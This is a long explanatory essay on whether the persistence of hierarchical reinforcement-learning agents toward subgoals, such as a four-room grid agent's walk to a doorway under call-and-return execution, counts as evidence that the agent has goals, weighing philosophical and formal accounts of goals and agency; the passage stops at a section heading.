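# Whether Subgoal Persistence Built into an Agent's Architecture Is Evidence That It Has Goals

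## Why an agent sticks with a subgoal: the background

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by reward. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, a simulated building or a robot's surroundings. It receives a number after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total over time. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the agent can choose whole courses of action, such as walking to a particular door, as well as small movements. Many of these courses aim at an intermediate state, called a subgoal. Agents of this kind sometimes keep heading for a subgoal after a better course has opened up. How strongly this apparent determination supports the conclusion that the agent wants to reach the subgoal depends on details of the program that an observer cannot see.

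### States, rewards and values

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999). At each discrete time step, the agent observes the state of the environment, $s$, and takes an action, $a$. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state. A policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The task reward is the reward for the whole job, such as +1 for reaching an exit and 0 for everything else. It stays fixed and determines which choices count as better or worse.

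Agents usually discount, meaning that a reward counts for less the later it comes. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward once for every step of delay, and the value of a state is the discounted total the agent can expect from there:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for the first step from $s$, $r_2$ the reward for the second, and so on. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a single reward of 1 for leaving through the exit, the exit cell has value 1 and a cell ten moves away has value $0.9^{10}$, about 0.35, if nothing goes wrong on the way. So shorter routes have higher values, even though the task reward does not depend on speed.

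### Options and their subgoals

Sutton and colleagues called a longer course of action an option and defined it by three parts, $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. $I$ is the set of states where the option may start. $\pi$ is the option's own policy, which picks the individual actions while the option runs. $\beta$ is the termination function, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state. Their everyday example is opening a door. This option may start wherever there is a door, its policy picks the actions of reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and it ends once the door is open. A single action is also an option, one that always ends after one step. A higher-level policy, $\mu$, chooses among the options.

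A designer gives an option a subgoal through its termination function, $\beta$. The designer chooses a set of states $G$ and assigns each a number, $g(s)$, for how desirable it is that the option end there. The option ends whenever it reaches a state in $G$ and nowhere else, so $\beta(s) = 1$ inside the set and $\beta(s) = 0$ outside it. An ordinary learning algorithm can train the option's policy to collect as much reward and subgoal value as possible. Sutton and colleagues left open where the subgoals come from. Because $\beta$ depends only on $G$, an improvement in some other course of action cannot end the option by itself.

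A separate calculation shows whether continuing is a good idea. $Q(s,o)$ is the value of following option $o$ from state $s$ until $o$ ends, and letting $\mu$ choose from then on. $V(s)$ is the average of these values over the options that $\mu$ might pick in $s$. If $Q(s,o)$ is lower than $V(s)$, the agent can expect more task reward from dropping $o$ and choosing again. Continuing with an option when switching would bring more task reward is suboptimal persistence.

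### One slip in a four-room grid

The standard illustration, again from Sutton and colleagues, is a grid of cells divided by walls into four rooms connected by doorways. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Each move succeeds with probability 2/3; otherwise the agent moves in one of the other three directions, each with probability 1/9. If a wall is in the way, the agent stays where it is. Every room has two options, one for each doorway. An option's termination function is 0 inside the room and 1 outside it, and the doorways count as outside.

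An agent starts in the upper-left room, and the exit is in the room diagonally opposite. In this example, both routes take fourteen moves (the lengths are only for illustration). The policy $\mu$ picks the east doorway, three cells to the right. On its first move the agent slips and lands one cell further south. The exit is now fifteen moves away by the east doorway and thirteen by the south one. Ignoring further slips, $Q(s, \text{east}) = 0.9^{15} \approx 0.21$ and $Q(s, \text{south}) = 0.9^{13} \approx 0.25$.

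What the agent does next depends on its execution rule, the part of the program that determines when it may choose a new option. The most common rule is call-and-return. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) defines it as a rule under which the agent picks an option, follows that option's policy until the termination function ends it, and only then picks again. In the example, the termination function is 0 everywhere in the room, so the agent goes back up one cell and across to the east doorway. It may choose again there, but the eastern route is shorter from the doorway, so it continues that way and arrives two moves later than it could have. The program never compared 0.21 with 0.25, although both numbers may have been in its table of learned values throughout.

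Interruption adds a comparison between $Q(s,o)$ and $V(s)$ at each step, and the agent abandons the option if $Q(s,o)$ is lower. If $\mu$ always picks the option with the highest value, $V(s)$ in the slipped cell is 0.25, and the agent turns south at once. Sutton and colleagues proved that, for fixed options and correct values, interrupting in this way never does worse than carrying on. Under per-step reselection, the agent chooses afresh at every time step, regardless of its previous option, and in the slipped cell it also goes south. The two rules differ when options tie. In the cell where the agent started, both routes take fourteen moves, so an interrupting agent would keep the doorway it had, while a reselecting agent could pick either one.

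In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) describe these rules using a single parameter, $k$. The agent checks every $k$ steps whether to replace its option. This gives call-and-return when $k$ is the option's full duration, and reconsideration at every step when $k$ is 1.

Under call-and-return, the agent's action in a cell depends on both the cell and the option that is running, which is easy to miss from outside. If $\mu$ had settled that first tie the other way, the agent would be walking south from the cell it slipped into, even with the same learned values and the same exit to reach. The two cases differ only in one stored variable, the name of the current option.

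Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the effect exactly for a case of this kind. Their agent crosses a small grid and receives a reward of −1 per time step. At one point, a random event moves it an extra step half the time, and after that event a different subtask is the better one. Running each subtask to its end (call-and-return) gives an expected return of −12, while choosing again at every step with the same learned policies (per-step reselection) gives −11. Liu and Jing give each subtask a termination function, which marks where its own objective ends, and a separate interruption function, which determines when control returns to the higher level. Call-and-return sets the two functions equal. Per-step reselection sets the interruption function to 1 everywhere and leaves the termination function unchanged. The subgoal,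 as training defined it, is therefore the same in both runs, and only the persistence differs.

### Why designers impose commitment

One good reason to use call-and-return despite these drawbacks is that it helps an agent explore. An untrained agent that picks every small movement at random mostly stays near its starting point, whereas one that picks a doorway at random and walks all the way there ends up somewhere new. In the four-room grid, Sutton and colleagues found that agents with doorway options reached the goal much sooner than agents without them, even in the first episode. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work for the view that better exploration is the main benefit of hierarchies.

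The same effect is visible in the movements of a robot arm. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025), the agent commits to short fixed-length sequences of actions, or chunks. The researchers recorded the position of the arm's tip every five time steps during training. The arm moved further between recordings than it did under a comparison method, which produced many pauses early in training. The researchers attribute the agent's faster learning to this more coherent movement. Liu and Jing tried the opposite policy, reselecting at every step from the beginning of training. In the two four-room settings where they compare the curves directly, this worked less well than committing during training and reselecting later.

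Commitment also saves computation. Choosing an option can take a lot of it, and Klissarov and colleagues mention a pass through a large neural network, a planning computation, or a language model's chain of reasoning. The longer the agent sticks with its choice, the less often it has to repeat that work. *SEAR* (2026), another chunking method, saves computation the same way in its simplest form, since an agent that executes $N$ actions in a row needs to consult its policy only once every $N$ steps.

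Options can also speed up planning. A standard planning method spreads value outwards from the goal in repeated sweeps over the grid. In the four-room example, each sweep extended the region of accurate values by only one cell when the agent planned with single moves. With doorway options, the region covered the rooms next to the goal after the first sweep and the whole grid after the second. This was the favourable case, because the goal was itself a doorway.

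These reasons do not all apply once an agent is trained. Exploration matters mostly while the agent is learning. Sutton and colleagues point out that the planning gain remains even if the agent never follows an option for more than one step, because the options have already been used to compute the values. The remaining reasons are the saving in computation and convention. Klissarov and colleagues describe call-and-return as the most widely used execution rule. When a hierarchical agent sticks with a subgoal, the first explanation to consider is its execution rule.

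Sticking with a subgoal can do more harm than wasting a step or two. *Engagement Process* (2026) includes a simulated patrol agent that works through routines at checkpoints while alarms go off elsewhere. A version that could not break off in the middle of a phase avoided the drawbacks of interruption but missed urgent alarms. It would be strange to infer that this version cared more about checkpoints than about alarms, since it had no way to leave.

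### Persistence by the clock

The simplest imposed persistence involves no subgoal. In the Arcade Learning Environment, a benchmark built from Atari games, the software repeats each action the agent picks for a fixed number of frames. Castro (2025) writes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that the usual number is now four, and that most agents therefore do not act purely on the current state. *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (2026) uses a fighting-game environment where the default is eight frames. It tries fixed values from 4 to 60 and also lets the agent pick the number.

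An agent that chooses how long to repeat an action may still be unable to stop early. *Select before Act* (2025) distinguishes open-loop methods, in which the agent predicts a duration and must complete it, from closed-loop methods, in which it decides at every step whether to repeat the action. Only closed-loop methods let the agent respond to an emergency partway through.

When an Atari agent repeats "left" for three extra frames, nobody takes this as a sign that it is devoted to going left. The walk to the east doorway has the same structure, since one decision produces several steps of behaviour with no check in between. The walk looks more like wanting because it lasts longer and ends at a recognisable place.

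Many two-level systems also change subgoals on a fixed schedule. A high-level policy, often called the manager, gives a subgoal to a low-level policy, the worker, and replaces it after a set number of steps. In the system Srivastava and Jerath (2026) describe in *S3*, the manager acts at times 0, $c$, $2c$ and so on, and the worker's reward depends on how close it gets to its current subgoal. Director, the agent in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (2022), gets a new goal every eight steps. Its manager may choose goals much further than eight steps away, and in practice it often learns to choose the most distant ones the worker can achieve. The worker cannot drop a goal during those eight steps, and may then lose it well before reaching it.

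### Two readings of the same walk

The agent in the grid carried on to the east doorway because its program contained no point at which it could have reconsidered. The designer chose that rule, and once the east option was running, the agent would have taken the same walk even if every value it had learned favoured the south doorway. This is the objection to counting its persistence as evidence that reaching the east doorway was a goal of its own.

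On the strategy reading, this kind of persistence reflects only an execution rule or a learned means to task reward. On the goal reading, it reflects an end that the agent itself pursues. Under call-and-return, both readings predict the walk equally well, so the walk isn't evidence for one over the other. Similarly, a passenger on a non-stop train will reach the terminus whether or not they still want to go there, so watching them stay on board doesn't show whether they do. This objection removes one piece of evidence that the agent has a goal, but it does not show that the agent lacks one.

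The execution rule explains why the agent didn't reconsider, but not why it corrected its course after the slip, going back up and across to the same doorway. That correction came from the option's policy. Designers sometimes write such policies by hand, but a learning algorithm can also produce them, in which case training has shaped something that steers towards a particular state. In other systems, including the one that Bacon and colleagues built, the agent also learns the termination function, so the stopping rule doesn't come entirely from the designer. Learned steering and learned stopping are better places to look for a goal than an inability to stop, although on the strategy reading the agent learned both because they increased its reward.

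Five checks could distinguish between the readings. Researchers could change the execution rule and see whether the agent still persists, and find out what training rewarded when the agent learned to stop. They could also move the agent to settings where the subgoal no longer serves the task, and remove the reward that taught the subgoal. Finally, they could look inside the network for a representation of the subgoal that drives the agent's behavior.

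## Deciding what "having a goal" means, and whether its origin matters

The results of those checks can count for or against a goal only once "goal" is defined, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about the definition. Some treat a goal as a useful way to describe behaviour. Others treat it as a commitment, as something represented inside the agent, or as a product of the agent's own learning. The agent in the four-room grid, which went back to the east doorway after its slip, is a good test case because whether it has a goal depends on which account is used.

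### Goals as useful descriptions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the influential view that a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps an observer predict its behaviour. He called such description the intentional stance. The observer could instead predict from how the system works, which is the design stance, or from its physical properties, which is the physical stance.

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) described a vending machine built to accept US quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine enters an internal state that loosely means "this is a quarter". A drinks company in Panama then picks the machine because it also accepts quarter-balboas, which have the same size and weight. The same internal state now means "this is a quarter-balboa", and accepting a US quarter counts as an error, although nothing inside the machine has changed.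 Dennett argued that human thoughts get their meaning in the same way, and that if the evidence supports two interpretations equally well, no deeper fact makes one of them right.

After the slip, the grid agent heads back to the east doorway, as it would from any other cell in the room. An observer can predict this by supposing that the agent wants to reach the doorway. Supposing that it wants to reach the exit quickly would lead the observer to expect a turn south instead. But the doorway supposition gives the wrong prediction once the agent reaches the doorway, because the agent walks straight on. Someone who knows the program needs neither supposition. They can use call-and-return to explain the walk and the change at the doorway, and to predict what the agent would do if the designer altered the termination function.

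So treating the doorway as the agent's goal is reasonable for an observer who has to predict its behavior without seeing the program, but fairly useless for one who can see it. This dependence on the observer is tolerable if, as Dennett held, there is no deeper fact to find, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped to learn something about the agent itself.

### Scoring behaviour against a possible goal

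MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is high when the assumption that an agent is pursuing some outcome predicts its actions much better than chance. A utility function, $U$, specifies the outcome by giving a number to each possible result. For an agent with policy $\pi$,

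$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

$D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the set of variables it depends on, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of actions available. $\Pi_U$ is a set of model policies containing the most random policy for each level of expected utility that an agent could reach, so an agent can score well without acting optimally. The formula finds the model policy that best predicts the agent's actions, then subtracts the score of a uniform random guess from that policy's score.

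In MacDermott and colleagues' worked example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best model policy does the same, and its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for choosing at random. MEG is the difference, 0.19. It would be 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, if the mouse always went towards the cheese, and 0 if it moved at random.

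If we ignore the finer details of the route, the agent also has two directions to choose from in the slipped cell. An agent that always heads for the east doorway from there scores 0.69 for the utility function "reach the east doorway". It also scores 0.69 for "reach the exit quickly", because an agent that reliably does the worst thing for a utility function is as predictable as one that reliably does the best. MacDermott and colleagues note this and suggest adding a sign, which would turn the second score into −0.69. "Reach the exit quickly" would score higher over a whole run, because the agent's moves from most other cells bring it closer to the exit.

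The score for the same program also depends on what the researcher includes in $\mathrm{Pa}_D$. Suppose that over many runs the agent passes through this cell equally often with the east option running and with the south option running. If $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ contains only the cell, the agent's choices look like coin tosses and MEG is 0 for every utility function. If it also contains the name of the running option, and the utility function rewards reaching whichever doorway that option leads to, MEG is 0.69 again.

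There is a more basic reason why a high MEG can't settle whether imposed persistence is evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than purely random. But the strategy reading isn't that the agent acts at random, and an agent that merely obeys its execution rule is just as predictable as one that wants to reach the doorway. Two agents with the same action probabilities get the same MEG, even if only one of them is free to turn round at every step.

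Another way to score behaviour is to compare the agent with other agents that might have been in its place. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, developed such a score for cases like a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. Let $P_\pi$ be the probability that the agent's policy leads to the event, starting from state $s$. $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy in a comparison set would give. Then

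$$\rho_\pi(s) = \frac{P_\pi - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}, \qquad \sigma(s) = P_{\max} - P_{\min}$$

The intention quotient, $\rho$, is 1 if the agent did as much as possible to bring the event about and 0 if it did as little as possible. The scope of agency, $\sigma$, is how much difference the choice of policy could have made. Cano Córdoba and colleagues find evidence of intention only when both numbers are above chosen thresholds. If the result is unclear, they generate variations on the scenario, such as a slower car or a pedestrian who comes into view earlier, and average over them.

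The researcher picks the comparison set. For the car, Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave out policies that drive unreasonably slowly, such as stopping when nobody is nearby. In the grid, this choice determines the result. The event here is reaching the east doorway, again ignoring further slips. If the comparison set includes policies that can turn south at any cell, $P_{\max}$ is 1, $P_{\min}$ is 0 and the agent's own probability is 1, so $\rho$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, the strongest possible evidence of intention. If the set includes only policies that obey call-and-return with the same options, every one of them reaches the doorway once the east option is running. $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ are then both 1, so $\sigma$ is 0 and $\rho$ is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, as it would be for the passenger on the non-stop train.

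The right set of policies depends on what the score is for. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes using the two measures to determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused unintended harm. Including policies that could have turned round makes sense for that purpose, since a manufacturer that sells a car unable to abandon a manoeuvre should be held responsible for that too. It makes less sense for judging whether the agent was pursuing the doorway for its own sake.

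Cano Córdoba and colleagues model the agent as a policy without memory, which picks one action for each state, although they discuss extending the method. A researcher would have to add the name of the running option to the state before applying the score to a call-and-return agent. The score also ignores delay. The agent wastes two moves but still reaches the exit, so its quotient for reaching the exit is also 1. For the event "reaching the exit within thirteen moves", the quotient would be 0.

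### Goals as commitments

As Cano Córdoba and colleagues remark, the designers of some older AI programs wrote beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly into the code, so an investigator can read them there instead of inferring them from behaviour. A call-and-return agent has something similar, the stored name of its current option. The theory behind the older programs also gives persistence a central place, so it's the most promising theory for someone who thinks the walk reveals a goal.

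The theory comes largely from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that intentions differ from desires in how they govern later thought and action. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly pick out two features that philosophers in this tradition attribute to intentions. Once formed, an intention tends to guide behaviour automatically unless something interrupts it. It is also stable, in that a person needs more evidence to reconsider it than they needed to form it.

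A running option fits the description of automatic guidance very well. It fits that of stability less well, because "more evidence" implies that some amount would be enough, and under call-and-return no amount is. A closer match would be an interrupting agent with a margin, which drops its option only if an alternative is better by at least, say, 0.1. After the slip, the eastern route is worth 0.21 and the southern one 0.25, so this agent would also continue east. It would turn south if the southern route were worth 0.31 or more. An observer who saw only a single walk couldn't tell the two agents apart.

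Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, made the idea of commitment precise by stating when an agent may drop a goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restates the definition as follows, with $x$ for the agent and $p$ for a condition that might come true:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{P-GOAL}(x,p) \equiv{}& \text{GOAL}(x, \text{LATER}\,p) \wedge \text{BEL}(x, \neg p)\\ &\wedge \text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x,p) \vee \text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p),\ \neg\text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER}\,p)\big)\end{aligned}$$

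In words, the agent has the goal that $p$ be true later and believes that $p$ is false now. It will not drop the goal before it believes either that $p$ is true or that $p$ will never be true.

Let $p$ be "the agent is at the east doorway", and take an option whose termination function is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Treat "this option is running" as the agent's goal and the agent's record of its position as its belief. While the option runs, the agent has the goal and believes that it hasn't arrived, and it drops the goal only on arrival. All the conditions of the definition hold because the designer chose that termination function. The impossibility clause doesn't change this, since it only gives the agent a second permitted reason to stop. If someone bricked up the doorway, an agent that never realized the way was blocked would keep pushing at the wall and would still satisfy the definition.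 (It would violate a separate assumption in the theory, that no agent persists forever.) The doorway options in the original four-room grid don't quite satisfy the definition, because they also end if the agent leaves through the other doorway.

The definition doesn't show that the option agent has a goal, because GOAL appears on its right-hand side. It only describes what persistence adds to a goal that the agent already has. To conclude that the option agent has a goal, we have to count "this option is running" as GOAL, which anyone who accepts the strategy reading would dispute.

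The definition's purpose also matters. Creel notes that Cohen and Levesque intended it as a specification for designing artificial agents. If a program meets the specification because it was built to, the programmer has succeeded, but we learn little about the program's inner life. Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) treats persistence even more openly as a setting, modeling different types of rational agent by imposing different conditions on how long beliefs, goals and intentions last.

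Creel reports a different objection from the computer scientist Munindar Singh, that persistence as Cohen and Levesque defined it requires neither effort nor ability. They had proved that an agent's persistent goal will eventually come true if the agent is always right about whether it has come true and won't come to believe it impossible before dropping it. Singh imagined having the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then a well-known German politician, should stand on top of Mount Everest. By the theorem, Kohl would get there even if neither he nor Singh tried.

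The grid agent does at least walk to the doorway. But Creel also lists four ways intentions should influence reasoning, taken from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, and the agent meets only one of them, because its option persists. The option doesn't prompt the agent to work out a plan, because the option's policy already fixes every move. It rules out no competing intentions, because the agent considers none until it reaches the doorway. The agent also forms no expectation of arriving that it could use to plan what comes next.

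### Goals as representations that combine

If a goal has to do more than keep an agent moving, it could be a representation that controls behaviour rationally, which is how Abel and Ho (2026) describe goals in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. Someone with the goal of running the Boston marathon trains, eats well and turns up on the day because those things make success more likely. Goals differ from desires, which may have no effect on what a person does, and from habits, which may continue when they no longer make sense.

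Goals also combine with each other and with new knowledge. Someone who wants to run the marathon and avoid injury will build up their training distance slowly, and if they then learn that stretching prevents injuries, they will start to stretch. Abel and Ho regard this ability to combine with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Outcome devaluation tests for it by making a formerly valued outcome worthless and seeing whether the behaviour stops. Abel and Ho do not present rational control and combination as necessary and sufficient conditions for a goal.

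In the simplest version of the grid agent, the east option's policy is a table with a move for each cell. Telling the agent that one cell on its route is now dangerous doesn't change the table. The agent can't combine "reach the east doorway" with "avoid that cell" without more training or some other way to compute a new route.

Combining two such tables doesn't help. Abel and Ho show why with a rat that wants a large piece of cheese and, depending on the situation, one of two smaller pieces on either side. Averaging the best routes for the two situations sends the rat straight to the large piece, past both small ones. If the rat combines the goals first, it finds a route that collects all three pieces. Similarly, averaging the moves of the east and south options would tend to take the grid agent diagonally towards a corner with no door. An agent that represented both doorways as goals could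 plan a route to one and then the other.

So on this account the fixed table is closer to a habit than to a goal, however long the agent sticks to it. An agent such as Director might be different, because its manager keeps giving its worker new subgoals, and each subgoal is a separate thing that the rest of the system can change. Whether the subgoal combines with new knowledge still has to be tested.

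Reinforcement learning also has a simpler convention, under which an agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. By this convention, the grid agent as a whole has the exit as its goal, and the doorway is a means to it. But a designer may have trained the east option's policy separately, with extra value for ending at the doorway, in which case that policy's goal is the doorway. One program then contains two learners with different goals, and it's unclear which to call "the agent".

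### Goals that learning creates

Fred Dretske, another philosopher, thought that behaviour counts as an agent's own action only if the agent's own learning explains it. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the conditions. The system must have an internal state that correlates with some feature of its surroundings, and it must learn to produce a certain output in that state, partly because of the correlation. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets these conditions. Red pellets put its visual system into a particular state, and because pecking is then rewarding, the bird learns to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. The state now causes pecking because of what it indicates, and Dretske was willing to call it a belief.

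Butlin argues that these conditions let in too much. AlexNet, a neural network that labels photographs, learned to answer "panda" when in a state that correlates with pandas, yet it pursues nothing. Its answers have no effect on which photograph it sees next. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning an output's contribution to later success. Reinforcement learning has this sensitivity built in. A common method, Q-learning, adjusts the estimated value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ in proportion to the error

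$$R + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward and $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of the best action in the next state. Suppose the east option's policy learns by this rule, with a value of 1 for arriving at the doorway and no other reward. Going up from the slipped cell earns nothing at once. Its estimated value rises because it leads to a cell three moves from the doorway, and training has already raised the value of moving on from there. The agent goes up because, in its own past, going up led towards the doorway.

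This account distinguishes parts of the walk that look the same from outside. If a programmer wrote the option's policy by hand, the agent resembles Butlin's example of a robot programmed to get through one particular maze. Its moves are useful, but they are not actions because no learning explains them. If the policy came from reinforcement learning, the moves are actions, and they remain so after the engineers switch learning off. A network that learned to copy the same moves from labelled examples would follow the same route without acting in this sense. A researcher would therefore have to look at the training history, because watching the walk could not show whether the agent is acting.

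The agent's failure to reconsider a subgoal comes from its call-and-return architecture, which its experience did not produce and could not have changed. Its steering toward the subgoal may still be its own doing, even though its persistence is not.

Butlin reserves goals for whole systems, because whole systems, not their parts, interact with their environments over time. Parts have functions, as the heart has the function of pumping blood. An option's policy is one part of a larger agent that learned to collect task reward, so reaching the doorway looks like the function of that part rather than a goal, while the whole agent has task reward as its goal. This is very close to the strategy reading.

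Butlin also sets a low bar on purpose. The 2022 account covers the most basic kind of agency and leaves out what it is to have a goal in mind or to act deliberately rather than from habit. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems that search ahead using a model of the environment are capable of something that could reasonably be called acting for reasons. The grid agent does no such search while it walks.

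### Whether the designer's choice disqualifies the agent

The objection to treating the walk as evidence was that the designer chose the rule behind it. A stronger claim is that whatever a designer chose cannot be the agent's own, and Dretske gives the best argument for it. A doorbell's ring means that someone is at the door only because people assigned it that function, and they could have made it mean something else. In a passage that Dennett quotes, Dretske calls such meaning "tainted with the purposes, intentions and beliefs" of the people who assign it. He thought that beliefs and desires explain only behaviour that an organism has learned during its life.

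The argument is strong when applied to the grid. A different execution rule would have changed the walk, but different learned values would not. The persistence therefore depends on the designer's decisions rather than the agent's experience, so an explanation of it should mention the designer's purposes and need not mention the agent's.

Dennett replied with a story about a survival machine. Someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century has themselves put into hibernation inside a giant robot. To protect its sleeping owner until 2401, the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. It may form alliances with other robots, or take up projects its owner would have hated. Dennett argued that if the robot's goals don't count because they derive from its owner's, then human goals don't count either. On the biologist Richard Dawkins's account, human beings are survival machines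 too, built by natural selection to preserve genes.

The same reply applies to persistence. Holton and colleagues suggest that sticking to goals might benefit people by saving them from constant rethinking, protecting them from passing temptations, and keeping them going when the payoff is far away. If natural selection made people persistent for reasons like these, nobody would conclude that a person who finishes a race on an injured leg has no goal of finishing.

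Dretske could accept part of this. He told Dennett that an artefact might come to have meanings of its own by learning, but couldn't have them at the moment of its creation. He was also prepared to deny that any beliefs or concepts are innate. Dennett's example of the newly hatched cuckoo makes this position awkward. The chick looks round the nest for other eggs and tries to roll them over the edge. It has learned nothing and surely doesn't understand what it is doing, but its behaviour has an obvious purpose. For Dretske, whether that purpose is the chick's own is an all-or-nothing question that depends on learning, while Dennett treats it as something to investigate.

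Dennett also discusses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's objection that Dretske needs a sharp line between the period when a state acquires its meaning and the period when that meaning is fixed. Fodor asked whether a whistle blows at the end of practice. Many artificial agents have something like this line, because engineers stop training them and release a fixed policy, so Dretske's view is easier to apply to them than to animals.

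The evolution reply works against the general principle that a disposition installed from outside can't belong to the agent, because that principle would also rule out evolved dispositions. But the reply doesn't show that the grid agent has the doorway as a goal. It supports treating designed and evolved dispositions alike, without settling which of them involve goals.

Where a disposition came from and whether it is organised around an end are separate questions. The cuckoo's behaviour is innate, but it is organised around getting the other eggs out of the nest. AlexNet's behaviour is learned but isn't organised around bringing anything about. An Atari agent's habit of repeating each action for four frames is neither learned nor organised around an end. A learned policy that steers towards a doorway from every cell in a room is organised around reaching that doorway.

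Call-and-return belongs in the same category as the repeated frames. The rule is the same whichever option is running, so it would hold the agent just as firmly to an option that walked in circles. This is a better reason to discount the persistence than the fact that a designer chose the rule. A hand-written policy that brings the agent back to the doorway after every slip also comes from a designer, but on Dennett's view, though not on Dretske's, that origin would be no reason to discount the policy's persistence.

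### Where the agent ends

All this assumes that we know what "the agent" refers to. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no single correct answer. They start from an account on which a system has agency if it has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, originates its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behavior to pursue them. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice the observer must make, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

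The physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick illustrates the boundary problem. Depending on the activity, the stick may count as part of the person or as part of the world. Similarly, an agent in reinforcement learning could include a whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the network's last few layers. The choice matters because the best possible policy can depend on where the boundary is drawn. Goals also depend on interpretation. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. An observer needs some further principle to dismiss these goals as trivial.

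The execution rule is like the stick in Bohr's example, which can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the outside world. If we draw the agent's boundary around the whole program, the call-and-return rule is part of the agent. The persistence then belongs to the agent, even though it is suboptimal because the agent took the worse route.

If we instead draw the agent's boundary around the higher-level policy and its learned values, the execution rule counts as part of the agent's surroundings. This agent chose between two equally long routes at the start and had no further choice to make until it reached the east doorway. It did nothing suboptimal, because the long way round happened to it between decisions.

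We could also draw the agent's boundary around the east option's policy alone. That agent acts at every step and always steers for the doorway. It didn't persist despite a better alternative, since dropping the option was never one of its actions. But it is now a whole system, so by Butlin's standard reaching the doorway could be its goal and no longer just the function of a part.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. They leave open how to pick a good frame, though they mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle. Their argument is philosophical, and they haven't yet formally defined a frame or given a proof. Even if they are right, some boundaries suit a question better than others. A court deciding who should pay for an accident has reason to treat the whole product as one thing. Someone asking what training has made the agent pursue has reason to draw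 the boundary around the parts that training changed, which leaves out a hand-written execution rule.

Where researchers draw the agent's boundary also affects what an experiment can show. If the execution rule belongs to the surroundings, replacing it puts the same agent in a new situation, and its behaviour there is evidence about what it was pursuing before. If the rule is part of the agent, replacing it creates a different agent, and someone who thinks the original agent had a goal could object that the researcher removed the goal along with the rule. Researchers can answer this objection only by deciding where the boundary lies before they run the test.

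The table applies each account to the same walk, taking the subgoal to be the east doorway.

| Account | What makes the doorway a goal | Does the call-and-return walk qualify? | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance (Dennett) | Attributing it improves predictions | Yes, for an observer who can't see the program | The goal predicts behaviour that knowledge of the design does not |
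| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | Pursuit of it predicts actions better than chance | Yes, if the decision can depend on the running option | Action probabilities across many states |
| Intention quotient (Cano Córdoba and colleagues) | The agent does nearly all it could to get there, and could have done otherwise | Only in comparison with policies that are free to turn round | High scores across varied scenarios |
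| Intention (Bratman) | It guides action and takes strong evidence to reopen | No, because no evidence could reopen it | The agent ignores small advantages elsewhere but gives way to large ones |
| Persistent goal (Cohen and Levesque) | The agent keeps the goal until it believes it achieved or impossible | Yes, by construction, if a running option already counts as a goal | Independent evidence of the goal and the beliefs |
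| Representation (Abel and Ho) | An internal state controls behaviour and combines with other goals and new knowledge | No, if the option's policy is a fixed table | Sensible new routes after a change in knowledge or in the outcome's value |
| Learned function (Dretske, Butlin) | The agent's own learning explains the behaviour | The steering may; the failure to reconsider does not | The training history of each part |

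## Separating the learned policy from the rule that executes it

Several of the accounts in the table depend on whether the agent would have kept heading for the doorway if its program had let it stop. A researcher can find out by changing only the execution rule. Training produces numbers (the weights of a network, or the entries in a lookup table) that determine what the agent chooses whenever it has a choice. The execution rule is usually a few lines of code around those numbers, so changing it doesn't require retraining.

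### How to run the check

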